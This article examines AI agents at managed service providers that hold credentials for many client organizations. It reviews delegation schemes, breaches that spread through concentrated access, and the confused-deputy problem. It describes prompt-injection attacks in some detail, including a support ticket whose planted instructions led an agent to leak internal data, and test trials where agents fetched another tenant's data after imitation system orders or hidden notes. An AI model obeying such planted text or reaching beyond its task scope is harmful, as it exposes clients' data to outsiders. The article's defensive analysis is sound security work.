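# AI agents operating with credentials that span many organizations at once

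## How one agent comes to hold many organizations' credentials

A managed service provider is a company that runs other organizations' computer systems under a continuing contract. A dental practice or small law firm with no technical staff pays such a company to set up accounts, install updates, watch for intrusions and help people who cannot log in. Some consultancies and some operators of shared administration software do similar work. Here, "provider" covers all of them, and a "client" is an organization that a provider serves. Providers have begun to connect AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools, to the accounts their staff use to reach clients' systems. A single agent run can then have working access to the systems of a dozen unrelated organizations.

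Managed service providers need access to their customers' systems to do their work. The UK government's *Relevant managed service providers* (2025), a policy paper on bringing these companies under security regulation, defines a managed service as the ongoing management of a customer's information technology by connecting to, or otherwise obtaining access to, the systems the customer relies on. A firm that only gives tax or legal advice by phone and email falls outside this definition. The paper describes providers' access as often "unprecedented", which is why attackers target them.

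Each employee has broad access because of how providers staff their work. Forty small clients do not produce enough work to keep forty engineers busy, so a provider pools its staff, and whoever is on shift must be able to handle the next request from any client. Engineers would lose much of the day if they had to ask for access each time.

### What the client grants

Microsoft keeps each organization's accounts and data in a tenant, a separate space inside the shared service. A provider's engineer has an account in the provider's tenant and needs access to the client's. For user accounts, email and documents, providers usually get this access through granular delegated admin privileges (GDAP). Microsoft's *Introduction to granular delegated admin privileges (GDAP)* explains that the client must explicitly approve the access. The client approves a list of administrative roles, such as the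 one that allows a provider to reset passwords and login methods. The provider then assigns the roles to security groups, which are lists of accounts in its own tenant, and decides which accounts are on them.

A GDAP grant has a maximum term of two years, but Microsoft lets either side switch on an automatic extension that adds six months at a time until someone switches it off. The provider can do this for a grant already in force without the client's consent. Grants can therefore continue past two years, except those that include the Global Administrator role, which gives control of the whole tenant and which Microsoft does not allow to extend automatically. The client can easily end the arrangement by opening the page that lists its partners, picking the provider and removing the roles, as described in Microsoft's *Understand customer-led removal of a GDAP relationship*. The provider's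 groups then lose access to that client.

GDAP is narrower than the scheme it replaces, which by default gave a provider's administrators access to all client tenants, but how much narrower depends on how the provider sets it up. Microsoft says providers can put all their staff in one group that manages every client, or set up separate groups to keep clients apart. The client does not choose between these configurations.

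Azure Lighthouse lets a provider manage a client's rented servers, networks and other cloud infrastructure on Microsoft's cloud. The client delegates all or part of a subscription (an account that holds such resources), and people in the provider's tenant receive fixed roles over it. The delegation has no built-in end date. The client can remove it at any time, but Microsoft notes that the provider can do so only if someone on its staff received a specific deletion role at the start. Lighthouse does not give access to Microsoft 365, the contents of storage or the secrets in a client's key vault. According to Microsoft's *View and manage service providers*, the provider's staff do not appear in the client's ordinary list of role assignments, so the client has to look under delegations instead. Because those staff sign in through the provider's tenant, the client's own sign-in rules never apply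 to them, though Microsoft records what they do in the client's activity log.

On Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, a client gives a provider access through a cross-account role. The client creates the role in its own account and attaches two policies to it. One lists what the holder of the role may do. The other states who may take on the role, identified by the provider's account number and an external ID. The provider generates a separate external ID for each client and must include it in every request, so that a request made for one client does not open another's account. To get access, a person or program at the provider calls an operation named AssumeRole, and AWS issues temporary credentials for that one client. These last one hour by default and 12 hours at most. The role itself stays in place until the client deletes it, which AWS's *SEC03-BP09 Share resources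 securely with a third party* (2023) tells clients to do once the third party no longer needs access. A client can also cut off sessions that are still running by following the steps in AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*.

Each credential AWS issues is short-lived and works for only one client, but the provider can keep requesting new ones for any of its clients. A program that runs under the provider's account, with permission to request credentials and a list of 40 clients' roles and external IDs, can access all 40 clients' accounts one after another.

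With remote monitoring and management tools, the provider installs a small program on each of the client's computers. The program reports to a central server and carries out the commands it receives, normally with administrator rights. (Vendors also call this program an agent, though it need not contain any AI. From here on, the word has only its AI sense.) The client grants permission to install the program, usually without a list of roles to approve or an expiry date, and anyone the provider lets into the central server gets the access. That access ends when someone uninstalls the program, and a client that changes providers often has to rely on the old provider to do that properly.

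Some systems have no delegation scheme, such as an on-site firewall, booking software, or the account with the company that registered the client's web address. For these, the client gives the provider a password, which the provider keeps in a password vault, an encrypted store that staff open with their own login. The vault controls who can look up a password but not what happens to a copy, so the only reliable way to withdraw access is to change the password. AWS advises clients against giving long-term credentials to third parties largely for this reason.

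A shared admin console puts existing grants on one screen but doesn't create new ones. With Azure Lighthouse, an engineer signs in once with the provider's credentials and sees every client that has delegated resources to that engineer on a page titled "My customers". From there, the engineer can query logs or review security alerts across several clients together. Microsoft offers a similar console for Microsoft 365. A client that withdraws its grant no longer appears on the screen. These consoles are optional. In July 2026, Microsoft compared Lighthouse with a newer product, Entra Tenant Governance, which runs on GDAP. With the newer product, the engineer signs in to each client's tenant in turn, under that client's sign-in rules, without a single screen for all clients.

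### One ticket and twelve open doors

Suppose a provider serves 40 clients, and one of its engineers belongs to groups that give access to 12 of them. The engineer's open ticket is a help request from one of those 12, a dental practice where an employee has a new phone and can no longer pass the second login check. Without AI, the engineer reads the ticket, opens the practice's tenant, resets the login method and closes the ticket. The same account could have opened the other 11 tenants, but the engineer had no reason to do so.

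A credential's entitlement is the full set of clients whose systems it can reach, in this case 12. The task scope is the client or clients whose systems the present task requires, in this case one. The entitlement changes perhaps a few times a year, when somebody edits a group or a client withdraws a grant, while the task scope changes with every ticket. None of the arrangements above records the task scope. When the engineer's account asks to change something in a tenant, Microsoft's software checks whether the account holds a suitable role there. It has no information about which ticket is open, so a request to the wrong one of the 12 passes the same check as a request to the right one. Human engineers usually keep to the task scope through attention and professional habit.

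Now the provider connects an agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent as a language model that repeatedly plans a step, acts and observes the outcome. The model only produces text. Software around it, which the report calls the harness, turns that text into actions and the outcomes back into text. The harness may also include approval checkpoints, where the agent stops until a person agrees.

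The agent acts through tools, which are operations the model can request by name, with blanks to fill in, such as searching the tickets, looking up a user or resetting a login method. Agents commonly find and call tools through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A vendor that publishes its ticketing system's operations through MCP makes them available to any agent that supports it. In the example, one of the blanks in the reset tool is the identifier of the client's tenant. The engineer used to pick the client by opening a page with its name at the top, but the model has to write the identifier, which it gets from the ticket, an earlier tool result or elsewhere in the preceding text.

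When the harness carries out the request, it attaches a token, a digital pass that a service uses to identify the caller and determine what the caller may do. This is different from the units of text that language-model engineers also call tokens. The model normally never sees the pass. It matters whose pass it is, and there are two common cases.

In the first arrangement, the engineer signs in and the agent works under that sign-in, so it has access to all 12 of the engineer's clients. Rob Allen of the security vendor ThreatLocker told an audience of providers that AI tools "have access to everything you have access to" (reported by Millward, 2026, in *ThreatLocker Exec*). Some security advice recommends this arrangement. Channel Insider's *Agentic AI Security Risks Increase Governance Demands for MSPs* (2026) lists "permission mirroring", under which an agent inherits exactly the permissions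 of the person who starts the task, among the controls that providers are adopting. This stops the agent from exceeding the engineer's permissions, but the agent can still reach all 12 clients when its task concerns only one.

In the second case, the provider creates a separate identity for the agent so that it can work at night or take tickets from the whole queue. The provider decides what the agent can access, and an agent meant to handle any ticket needs access to all 40. Microsoft's Tenant Governance supports this directly. A provider can register its own application once, and each client that accepts the relationship gets a matching account for that application, with the same permissions everywhere.

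The number of tokens differs between systems. Under Azure Lighthouse, one token issued in the provider's tenant can work for every delegated client. Under GDAP or AWS roles, the harness has to fetch a separate token for each client, and remedies that give the agent one client's credential at a time rely on this separation. A session is one continuous run of an agent, with one set of credentials and one context window. But if the session can fetch any of the 12 clients' tokens whenever the model requests one, its entitlement still covers all 12 clients.

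The context window is all the text the model works from when it chooses its next step. At the start, it holds the provider's standing instructions and the dental practice's ticket. Every tool result is then added: the employee's record, the practice's login policy, perhaps a list of its recent sign-ins. If the engineer finishes that ticket and asks the agent to look at one from a law firm in the same session, the practice's records stay in the window unless the harness removes them. The model works from the whole window at once, and nothing separates one client's text from another's unless somebody has built that in.

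An agent's memory consists of notes that it stores in one session and retrieves in later ones, for instance that the practice's office manager approves login resets by phone. Such a note saves time on the practice's next ticket. Depending on how the provider has filed it, the agent may also retrieve it while working for the other 39 clients.

None of this expands the access any client has granted. The dental practice approved a set of roles for the provider but does not control the provider's staff lists, and an agent working under an engineer's sign-in needs no new approval. The practice's logs record the agent's actions under the engineer's identity. In *AI agents are gaining employee-level access. How partners can stop over-privileged automation*, an opinion piece in the trade press, Jebara (2026) complains that an agent can hold credentials and make decisions without its identity ever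 entering the processes that govern employees, and that its permissions often get less scrutiny than a new employee's. Jebara gives no figures, but the complaint is plausible because the delegation schemes do not require a provider to tell the client that a program is doing some of the work.

### How far providers have gone

Nearly all the numbers on adoption come from companies that sell to providers, and they measure different things. In mid-to-late 2025, the analyst firm Omdia ran polls of providers and technology buyers for a white paper commissioned by SuperOps, which makes software for providers. Each poll had 300 to 400 respondents. According to the summary in ITSM.tools' *The MSP Agentic AI Execution Gap in Service Delivery*, 70% of providers said they used agentic AI internally and 30% did not use it at all. Only 10% had deployed it primarily in the service desk or in security and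 compliance, where an agent would touch clients' systems most. Omdia placed most organizations at a stage where AI sorts problems and recommends actions while people do the work.

Later surveys give higher figures for operational use. Kaseya, which also sells software to providers, surveyed more than 1,000 of them for its 2026 report and found 53% using AI to automate work such as ticketing, patching and monitoring, according to ITPro's *AI demand soars as traditional deal sizes shrink, Kaseya reports*. SC Media's *MSPs lead in AI security adoption over in-house teams, report finds* (2026) describes a survey of 1,600 people across nine countries by the security vendor Cynet, in which providers reported AI tools in 60% of their security functions, compared with 44% for in-house teams. Automating ticketing can mean only sorting the queue, so the 10% and 53% figures don't show a fivefold rise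 in a year. *10 AI Use Cases Driving Real MSP Productivity Gains Right Now* (Fairfield, 2026) describes AI that categorizes and routes requests and, "in some cases", resolves them.

By their own accounts, individual companies have gone further. Sandy McGrath, president of the Canadian provider MIPGlobal, said the company was cancelling vendors' products and replacing them with agents built in-house that work "directly with our systems", saving about $1,200 a month so far (Fairfield, 2026, *AI Coding Upends The MSP Software Model*). PwC, a large consultancy, reports rapid growth in "managed service 2.0", its term for managed services run with agents (Millward, 2026, *How Solution Providers Are Putting AI Agents To Work*).

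None of these figures measures how many clients one agent session can reach, so the share of providers running agents with credentials for many clients is unknown. At most, the evidence shows that it is common for providers to run agents internally and common for their staff accounts to span clients.

The reasons for wanting a single session across clients are easier to see, although they have to be pieced together. The first is labor, which Omdia puts at around 40% of a provider's costs. Omdia names simple tickets, such as password resets and account unlocks, as the obvious place to start. Skilled technicians are also getting harder to find. In Kaseya's survey, the share of providers reporting trouble finding them rose from 9% to 16% in a year. Simple tickets from all clients arrive in one queue, so an agent that can serve only one client has to be set up 40 times, once per client, or restarted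 with new credentials at every ticket. Either way, the provider loses some of the labor savings.

Some work also spans clients by nature. When a provider with 40 clients learns of a serious software flaw, it wants to know immediately which of them run the affected version, and Microsoft built cross-tenant queries into its consoles for this type of question. Omdia's advice to providers also leads toward access across clients. Omdia tells them to begin by connecting their remote management and business systems so that data flows between monitoring, ticketing and billing, arguing that agents otherwise lack the context to make reliable decisions. A typical provider keeps every client's records together in those systems.

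In Omdia's polls of providers, 47% of respondents named governance and compliance as the main barrier to agentic AI, while 16% named a lack of technical expertise. The first open question ITSM.tools lists under governance and compliance is which data an agent may access.

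## How far one stolen credential or hijacked session reaches

If an engineer's account can access 12 clients' tenants, anyone who steals its token can access all 12. An intruder can instead hijack the agent that uses the token by planting instructions in text the agent will read, which is called prompt injection. Services accept the hijacked agent's requests because the token is genuine. In both cases, the intruder can reach everything the session is authorized to access, even if the task concerned only one client.

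Several breaches since 2021 show how far one failure can spread through concentrated access. Those described here began with flawed software or stolen credentials rather than a hijacked agent, so they do not show how often hijackings succeed.

### Breaches that spread from one supplier

In July 2021 a criminal group called REvil attacked providers through VSA, Kaseya's remote monitoring and management product. Flaws in the software let the attackers get past the login without a stolen password on central servers that providers ran themselves. According to Kaseya's incident report, quoted by TechTarget, they then used "standard VSA product functionality" to install ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. The clients' computers ran the commands because they came from the usual server.

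Kaseya (2021) reported that the attack breached about 50 of its more than 35,000 customers and affected 800 to 1,500 local businesses that those customers managed, such as dental offices and restaurants. That is about 16 to 30 businesses for each breached customer. Rapid7 (2021) reproduces a later company statement that gives fewer than 60 customers and fewer than 1,500 businesses.

Four years later an intruder stole many access tokens from Salesloft, a sales-software company whose AI chat agent, Drift, talks to visitors on its customers' websites. Hundreds of companies had given Drift tokens for their accounts at Salesforce, where they keep customer records. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, which summarizes an investigation by the security firm Mandiant, the intruder had access to the account where Salesloft stored its code between March and June 2025. From there the intruder moved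 into Drift's AWS cloud environment and took the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other services.

From 8 to 18 August, the intruder used the tokens to export large volumes of data from companies' Salesforce accounts, then searched the data for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for the data-storage service Snowflake, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, the report by Google and Mandiant (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). On 28 August, the investigators added that the intruder had also used stolen tokens for Drift's email connection to get into a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google now advised Drift's customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as compromised.

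Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organizations. Later accounts tend to repeat the figure without the word "potentially". Fewer organizations may have lost data, though Cloudflare (2025), one of the victims, also writes of hundreds.

Each company had granted its own token, which gave access only to that company's account. This separation did not protect the companies, because Drift kept the tokens where one intruder could take them all. The intruder took them from storage, so the theft did not involve the language model behind the chat agent. A provider that holds 40 narrow credentials in one place runs the same risk.

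The theft also affected customers of Drift's customers. The intruder took the text of support cases from Cloudflare, a network services company whose customers had sometimes pasted passwords and keys into those cases. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text and replaced them all, without seeing any sign of misuse. A provider's ticketing system is likely to hold similar material about every client.

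Two breaches reported in 2026 are closer to the situation of a provider that uses agents. Capstone Technologies Group's *UNC7017 Uses Compromised ConnectWise Credential to Sign In to 173 Microsoft 365* describes an intruder who used one credential, from a backup product that ConnectWise sells to providers, to sign in to 173 organizations' tenants from a single IP address. The intruder may not have taken data from all of them.

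The other breach hit Mittwald, a German web host that ran an MCP server, which let customers' AI assistants manage their hosting accounts. An attacker found a flaw in the server, read the session tokens of customers who used it and compromised 56 customer projects, according to *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026), which draws on Mittwald's incident report. Mittwald had added the server as a convenience, and every customer who connected an assistant passed a working token through it. Mittwald believes the attacker used AI tools, but the only evidence it has offered is the timing of log entries.

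### Two weaknesses that researchers found

Researchers have also found weaknesses in agent platforms before any known attacker used them. One concerns Microsoft Entra, which handles sign-ins for Microsoft tenants. Entra lets an organization define a template, which Microsoft calls a blueprint, and create agents from it in its own and other tenants. Datadog Security Labs' three-part series *Entra Agent ID* (2026) explains that these agents have no credentials of their own. The template's credential authenticates all of them, up to 250 per tenant, in every tenant that uses the template. Anyone who can add a credential to the template can therefore act as any of its agents in any of those tenants.

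Datadog Security Labs demonstrated this with two test tenants, one for a parent company and one for its subsidiary. The parent had published the template, and the subsidiary used an agent made from it to help employees who had lost access to their accounts. Starting from a compromised administrator account in the parent's tenant, the researchers acted as that agent and gained full control of the subsidiary's tenant. Microsoft does not allow agents to hold the Global Administrator role, but this agent didn't need it, because an agent that can restore users' access can also give an intruder access to an administrator's account. The dental practice's ticket in the earlier example requires much the same power.

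It's debatable whether this is a flaw. Entra works as Microsoft designed it, and Datadog Security Labs notes that any third-party application carries the same kind of risk. But the template puts more identities, with more varied permissions, behind one credential. If a provider publishes one template to 40 clients, the security of all 40 clients' agents depends on who can edit the template in the provider's tenant.

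The second weakness was plainly a mistake by ServiceNow, which sells a platform on which companies run their help desks and other internal workflows. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found that a component for connecting outside chatbots to ServiceNow's agents came with the same secret in every customer's copy (CVE-2025-12420). Anyone who knew the secret could contact any customer's system where the component was active and pose as an employee by giving that person's email address, without a password or a second login check.

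According to AppOmni, the impersonation alone did fairly little harm, since the replies went to an address the attacker didn't control. It became serious because ServiceNow also supplied an agent that could create almost any kind of record and had the same identifier everywhere. Costello showed that an outsider posing as an administrator could use this agent to create a new administrator account. ServiceNow has since removed the agent. Costello told TechInformed that "all customers were at risk", although AppOmni's report limits the problem to certain versions of two applications.

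GCVE (2026), a copy of the catalog entry, gives a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and includes a January 2026 assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that lists exploitation as "none". TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation* also reports no known attacks at the time of disclosure. The ServiceNow and Entra cases show what an attacker could have reached, while attackers did get in in the Kaseya, Drift, ConnectWise and Mittwald cases.

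### An illustration with 40 clients

Simple arithmetic shows why sharing increases the potential harm so quickly. Every number is assumed for illustration, since nobody has measured the rates.

If a provider has 40 clients, a compromise that starts at one can reach any of the other 39. That makes 40 × 39 = 1,560 routes, counting each direction between two clients separately. For an engineer whose credentials cover 12 clients, there are 12 × 11 = 132. None of these routes is open if each client's work runs in a session that can reach only that client.

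Now suppose that each client has a 1% chance per year of holding text that hijacks the agent, for example in an email or a ticket. With separate sessions, each client faces only its own 1%, and the expected number of clients affected in a year is 40 × 0.01 = 0.4. In a fully shared session, a hijacking that starts with any client exposes all of them. A client escapes only if none of the 40 holds such text, which has a probability of 0.99 multiplied by itself 40 times, or about 0.67. So each client's chance of exposure is

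1 − 0.99^40 ≈ 0.33,

and the expected number affected is 40 × 0.33, or about 13.

The chance that at least one client's text hijacks the agent in a given year is 33%, whether the sessions are separate or shared. In a year when that happens, the hijacking affects about 1.2 clients on average if sessions are separate, and all 40 if they share one.

Sharing a session also removes most of the benefit of a client's own caution. If the law firm screens its mail so well that its own 1% risk falls to zero, it faces no risk with separate sessions. In the shared session, its risk only falls from 33.1% to 32.4%, because the other 39 clients' text still reaches the same agent. If instead one careless client has a 10% risk, everyone's risk rises to about 39%.

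The calculation assumes that the 40 clients' risks are independent, but they often won't be, because many clients use the same software and receive the same suppliers' emails. In the extreme case, a malicious message goes to all 40 clients or to none. There is then a 1% chance that all 40 are affected, and the expected number is 0.4 with or without sharing. Real cases presumably lie between this extreme and full independence. The more closely the clients' risks are correlated, the more the estimate of 13 is too high.

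The calculation uses the same 1% for both arrangements, but an attacker has more reason to write hijacking text for an agent that can access 40 companies than for one that can access only a dental practice, which would raise the shared figure. The calculation also assumes that every hijacking can reach every client, which is true only if the session can obtain credentials for all 40. For the 12-client engineer, the same formula gives each client about an 11% chance of exposure. An exposed client may still avoid a loss, because an intruder may stop at the first useful account or the provider may notice in time.

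### Whether central control makes up for it

Providers can answer that centralized access, although it spreads failures, also makes them faster to repair. A provider can use one console to install an update or cancel a credential for 40 clients in an afternoon. Small businesses acting separately would take weeks, and some would never do it.

Central patching is a clear advantage when a researcher finds a flaw before any attacker does. AppOmni reported the ServiceNow flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it on 30 October. Customers whose systems ServiceNow hosted didn't have to do anything, while those who ran the software themselves had to install the update.

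Kaseya similarly says that it saved thousands of businesses by shutting down access within an hour of the first warning. CISA's *Kaseya Ransomware Attack* reports that Kaseya turned off the servers it hosted and advised customers to turn off their own. The attack had come through the customers' own servers, and Kaseya found no evidence that anyone on the hosted version was compromised. That fits the argument for central control but doesn't establish that central control protected the hosted customers. The shutdown also took the tool away from many clients that had not been attacked. Kaseya began to restore the hosted service only on 11 July, nine days later, and CISA told affected clients to go back to installing updates by hand.

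In the Drift case, central revocation worked but came too late. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled every token that linked Drift to Salesforce. The intruder had finished with Cloudflare three days earlier, after copying the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. Notification took longer still, and Cloudflare learned only on 23 August that it was affected. Drift's other connections had to be cut separately. Google cancelled the email tokens, and customers who had connected Drift with their own keys had to revoke those keys themselves. Kolhe, who works for the identity-software company Okta, blames the lack of any shared signal that would cancel a token everywhere at once (Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*). That explanation fits these other connections better than the Salesforce tokens, which were all cancelled in one action.

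Central control may also belong to the provider rather than the client at risk. A client that uses an agent made from a provider's Entra template can disable the agent in its own tenant but, according to Datadog Security Labs, cannot see or manage the template's credentials. If an intruder adds a credential to the template, the client has to wait for the provider to notice.

The 40-client illustration gives a rough estimate of how effective faster repair would have to be to match separate sessions. Suppose the provider reacts so quickly that a hijacking has only a 10% chance of spreading from the first client to any other given client. The expected number of clients affected then drops from 13 to about 1.9, still nearly five times the 0.4 for separate sessions. Better patching could instead make hijackings rarer, but to bring a fully shared session down to 0.4, it would have to cut each client's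 yearly chance of being hijacked from 1% to about 0.025%, a fortyfold reduction.

A provider can manage updates and revocation from one place and still give each session a credential for a single client, as later sections describe. Central control is therefore a good reason to keep the console, but a weak reason to let a session that is resetting a dentist's login reach 11 other tenants.

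## When an agent uses its authority for the wrong party

While the agent works on the dental practice's ticket, it also has valid credentials for 11 other clients. Someone with no rights at the law firm can obtain its records by getting the agent to request them. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when it is led to use its legitimate authority for someone who has no right to it. The problem is older than language models, and engineers have known a good remedy for decades, but that remedy relies on a property of ordinary programs that agents lack.

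### The compiler and the billing file

The standard example comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also recorded which language features people used. Tymshare kept those statistics in a system directory, so it gave the compiler permission to write to any file there.

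The same directory held Tymshare's billing records. One customer learned the billing file's name and told the compiler to write debugging output to it. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the records, and Tymshare lost them.

Hardy finds a problem with each obvious repair. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to the system directory, but some people had legitimate access to files there. It could check a list of sensitive files, but somebody would have to add each new one to the list. Tymshare instead added a command that let the compiler state, for each request, whether it was using its own permission or the customer's. That would have protected the billing file, but some programs soon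 needed more than two kinds of authority.

Hardy argued that the compiler drew its authority from both Tymshare and the customer and could not keep the two apart. The customer supplied only a file name, and the permission to write came from Tymshare. Hardy's remedy is for the customer to give the compiler a capability instead of a name. A capability is a reference that both identifies a file and authorizes writing to it. A customer with no right to the billing file has no capability for it, and so cannot pass one to the compiler. The compiler has its own capability for the statistics file and uses it only for statistics.

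In the provider's case, the tenant identifier that the model passes to the reset tool corresponds to the file name, and the engineer's token corresponds to the compiler's permission.

### The same problem between companies

AWS's *The confused deputy problem* describes how this can happen between two customers of one provider. The name of the role that lets the provider into a customer's AWS account isn't secret.

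Suppose the law firm has given the provider the name of its role. A dishonest company then signs up with the same provider and gives the law firm's role name as its own. When that company asks for a report on its account, the provider's software takes on the law firm's role. AWS allows this because the law firm's role trusts the provider, so the dishonest company receives a report on the law firm's account.

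The external ID, which is different for each client, prevents this. Say the law firm's ID is 12345 and the dishonest company's is 67890. The provider can assume the law firm's role only by presenting 12345. When the dishonest company makes a request, the provider's software attaches 67890, because that is the ID of the client it is serving. The IDs don't match, so AWS refuses the request.

The provider sends the ID to show AWS which client it is acting for, because the role name alone doesn't show this. The ID doesn't need to be secret like a password, and AWS notes that anyone with permission to view the role can read it. Even if the dishonest company knows the ID, it can't make the provider send it.

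AWS can't tell whether the provider has attached the right ID, so the protection depends on the provider's code being correct. The security company Praetorian reported in *AWS IAM Assume Role Vulnerabilities Found in Many Top Vendors* that 37% of the 90 vendors it examined had not implemented the external ID correctly. Another 15% displayed it correctly to customers but didn't properly validate it on their servers, so about half were open to the attack. AWS advises providers to test each new role with and without the correct ID, and not to store any role that can be assumed without it.

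When providers implement the external ID correctly, it works because ordinary software follows a fixed rule to select it. The program looks up which client is logged in and attaches that client's ID, and nothing the client types can change which ID is attached.

### Why a language model breaks the remedy

Many services that hold several organizations' data let the caller name a tenant, check that the caller is entitled to that tenant's data, and return it. In *The Stochastic Deputy*, Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) point out that this is safe only if the calling program's code determines which tenant the request names, a premise that designers rarely state. An attacker who wants another tenant's data then has to change the code or steal the credential.

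The premise fails when a language model fills in the tenant, because the model's choice depends on everything in its context window, and outsiders can often put text there. Baig and colleagues call such a caller a stochastic deputy ("stochastic" means involving chance) if it meets three conditions. First, it has more authority than the current request needs and selects which part to use. Second, nothing guarantees that it selects correctly, and the same input may lead to different selections. Third, it receives instructions and data through a single channel, so anyone who can add text to that channel can introduce instructions that compete with those of the person it works for.

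An agent under the 12-client engineer's sign-in meets all three conditions. Tymshare's compiler also had more authority than it needed, but programmers could change its code so that it used each permission for the right purpose. An agent can be instructed to act only for the dental practice, but that instruction is text in the same context window as whatever an attacker has written. Testing can't guarantee that the agent will follow the instruction, because a thousand clean runs show that failures are rare but don't rule out a failure on the next run.

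The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published a similar argument in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a website form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never treats data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. David C calls models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

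Capabilities can still help if the provider gives the agent only the one for the dental practice. They are weaker if the provider gives the agent 12 and relies on it to pick the right one. The external ID has the same limit. If the model names the law firm and the harness looks up the matching ID, AWS receives a valid ID and grants access to the law firm's account.

Baig and colleagues express the consequence in a formula:

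Reachable(p) = ⋃ Rows(t), for all t in E(p)

Here p is the caller, E(p) is the caller's entitlement, and Rows(t) is the data belonging to tenant t. The symbol ⋃ means the union, or everything in any of the sets. For the engineer, E(p) contains 12 clients, so one successful injection puts all 12 clients' data within reach. The open ticket doesn't appear in the formula. If the clients have roughly equal amounts of data, about 92% of what the session can reach belongs to the 11 clients other than the dental practice.

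The formula gives the maximum possible damage, not the likely loss. It covers only reading data, but the same reasoning applies to changes such as resetting a login.

If the law firm asks for a login reset, the agent should do it, but if text in the dental practice's ticket asks for the same reset, it shouldn't. Microsoft receives an identical request in both cases, so checking the credential more carefully wouldn't help. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) argues that whether an action is a violation depends on whose instruction led to it. To detect a violation, a defense would have to identify which text the agent was following and where that text came from. Siu and colleagues treat this as an ideal that practical defenses may only approximate, because they would have to infer the answer from the workings of a neural network.

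In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) likewise treat prompt injection as a way around authorization. They want each tool call checked for whose authority it uses and for what task. None of the providers' delegation schemes records this.

### A support ticket from outside

Researchers at the security vendor Cato Networks demonstrated such an attack on Atlassian products. Atlassian's Jira Service Management lets outsiders file support tickets for a company's staff to handle, and in May 2025 Atlassian released an MCP server that let agents read and act on these tickets. The following month, *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger, 2025) described what happened when the researchers filed a ticket containing instructions.

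A support engineer used an agent to process a ticket from an outsider who never had access to the MCP server. The agent followed the instructions in the ticket with the engineer's permissions, collected internal data that the outsider had no right to see, and wrote it into the ticket, where the outsider could read it.

Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, attributes the weakness to the server's combined ability to read private data, take in text from strangers and send messages that strangers could see. He considers any tool with all three abilities insecure by design, and recommended that a person approve any reply an attacker might be able to read. He was unsure whether Atlassian had fixed the weakness.

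In a note to customers, Atlassian acknowledges that models are "highly susceptible to unexpected instructions". It recommends giving agents as little access as possible, asking a person to approve changes and logging what agents do. These precautions are sensible, but they leave most of the work to the customer.

Waizel and colleagues show that the attack can work, but they don't report how often it does, and their employer sells controls for this kind of risk. Their demonstration stayed within one organization. At a provider, the same attack could cross from one client to another. Anyone who can email the dental practice's support address may be able to get text into the provider's queue. If that text includes a request for the law firm's records, an agent with access to 12 clients can open the ticket, follow the request, and send the records in an ordinary reply. The provider can't just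 remove the agent's ability to reply, since answering tickets is much of the agent's job.

David C repeats a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Under this rule, an agent reading the dental practice's ticket could do only what the ticket's sender could do, so it could not open the law firm's files.

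### An experiment with 373 trials

Baig and colleagues tested how much a tool's design affects what an agent can access. They used a commercial hotel management system in which each hotel is a tenant. In each trial, an agent received a hotel task and a tool for looking up reservations. The user was entitled to access three hotels but was working in only one.

They compared three designs:

- **Checked parameter.** The agent had to name a hotel in each request, and the server checked that the user was entitled to it. This is normal, competent practice.
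- **No parameter.** The tool had no place to name a hotel. The server took the hotel from the session.
- **Standing instruction.** The tool was the same as in the checked-parameter design, but the agent also had an instruction never to retrieve another hotel's data and to ignore any text asking it to.

The experiment also used four kinds of request. The control was a harmless task that needed only the current hotel. In the plausible request, the user claimed to be comparing properties and asked for the same figures for another hotel. The other two were obvious injections: a message in the user's turn that imitated a privileged system order, and an instruction hidden in the guest notes of a reservation the tool returned.

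The eight models came from five developers: Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, three versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna) and two small models, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B. A trial counted as a leak if the tool returned any data from another hotel. Baig and colleagues identified leaks from the server's log rather than from the agents' own accounts.

The table gives the leaks for the checked parameter without the standing instruction.

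| Model | Plausible request | Imitation system order | Instruction in guest notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 3 of 3 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 | 18 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
| GPT-5.6 (three versions) | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| All models | 26 of 41 | 37 of 66 | 9 of 66 |

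With the plausible request, agents asked for the other hotel's data in 26 of 41 trials, and the server supplied it all 26 times. The server would do so every time, because its code approves any hotel the user is entitled to. This confirms that correctly checking the user's entitlement does not enforce the task scope. How often the agents asked depends heavily on the mix of models. Claude accounts for 18 of the 26 leaks, and more trials with GPT-5.6 would have lowered the rate.

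Several agents raised the question of authorization and supplied the data anyway. One asked the user to confirm that they had clearance, but included the other hotel's figures in the same answer.

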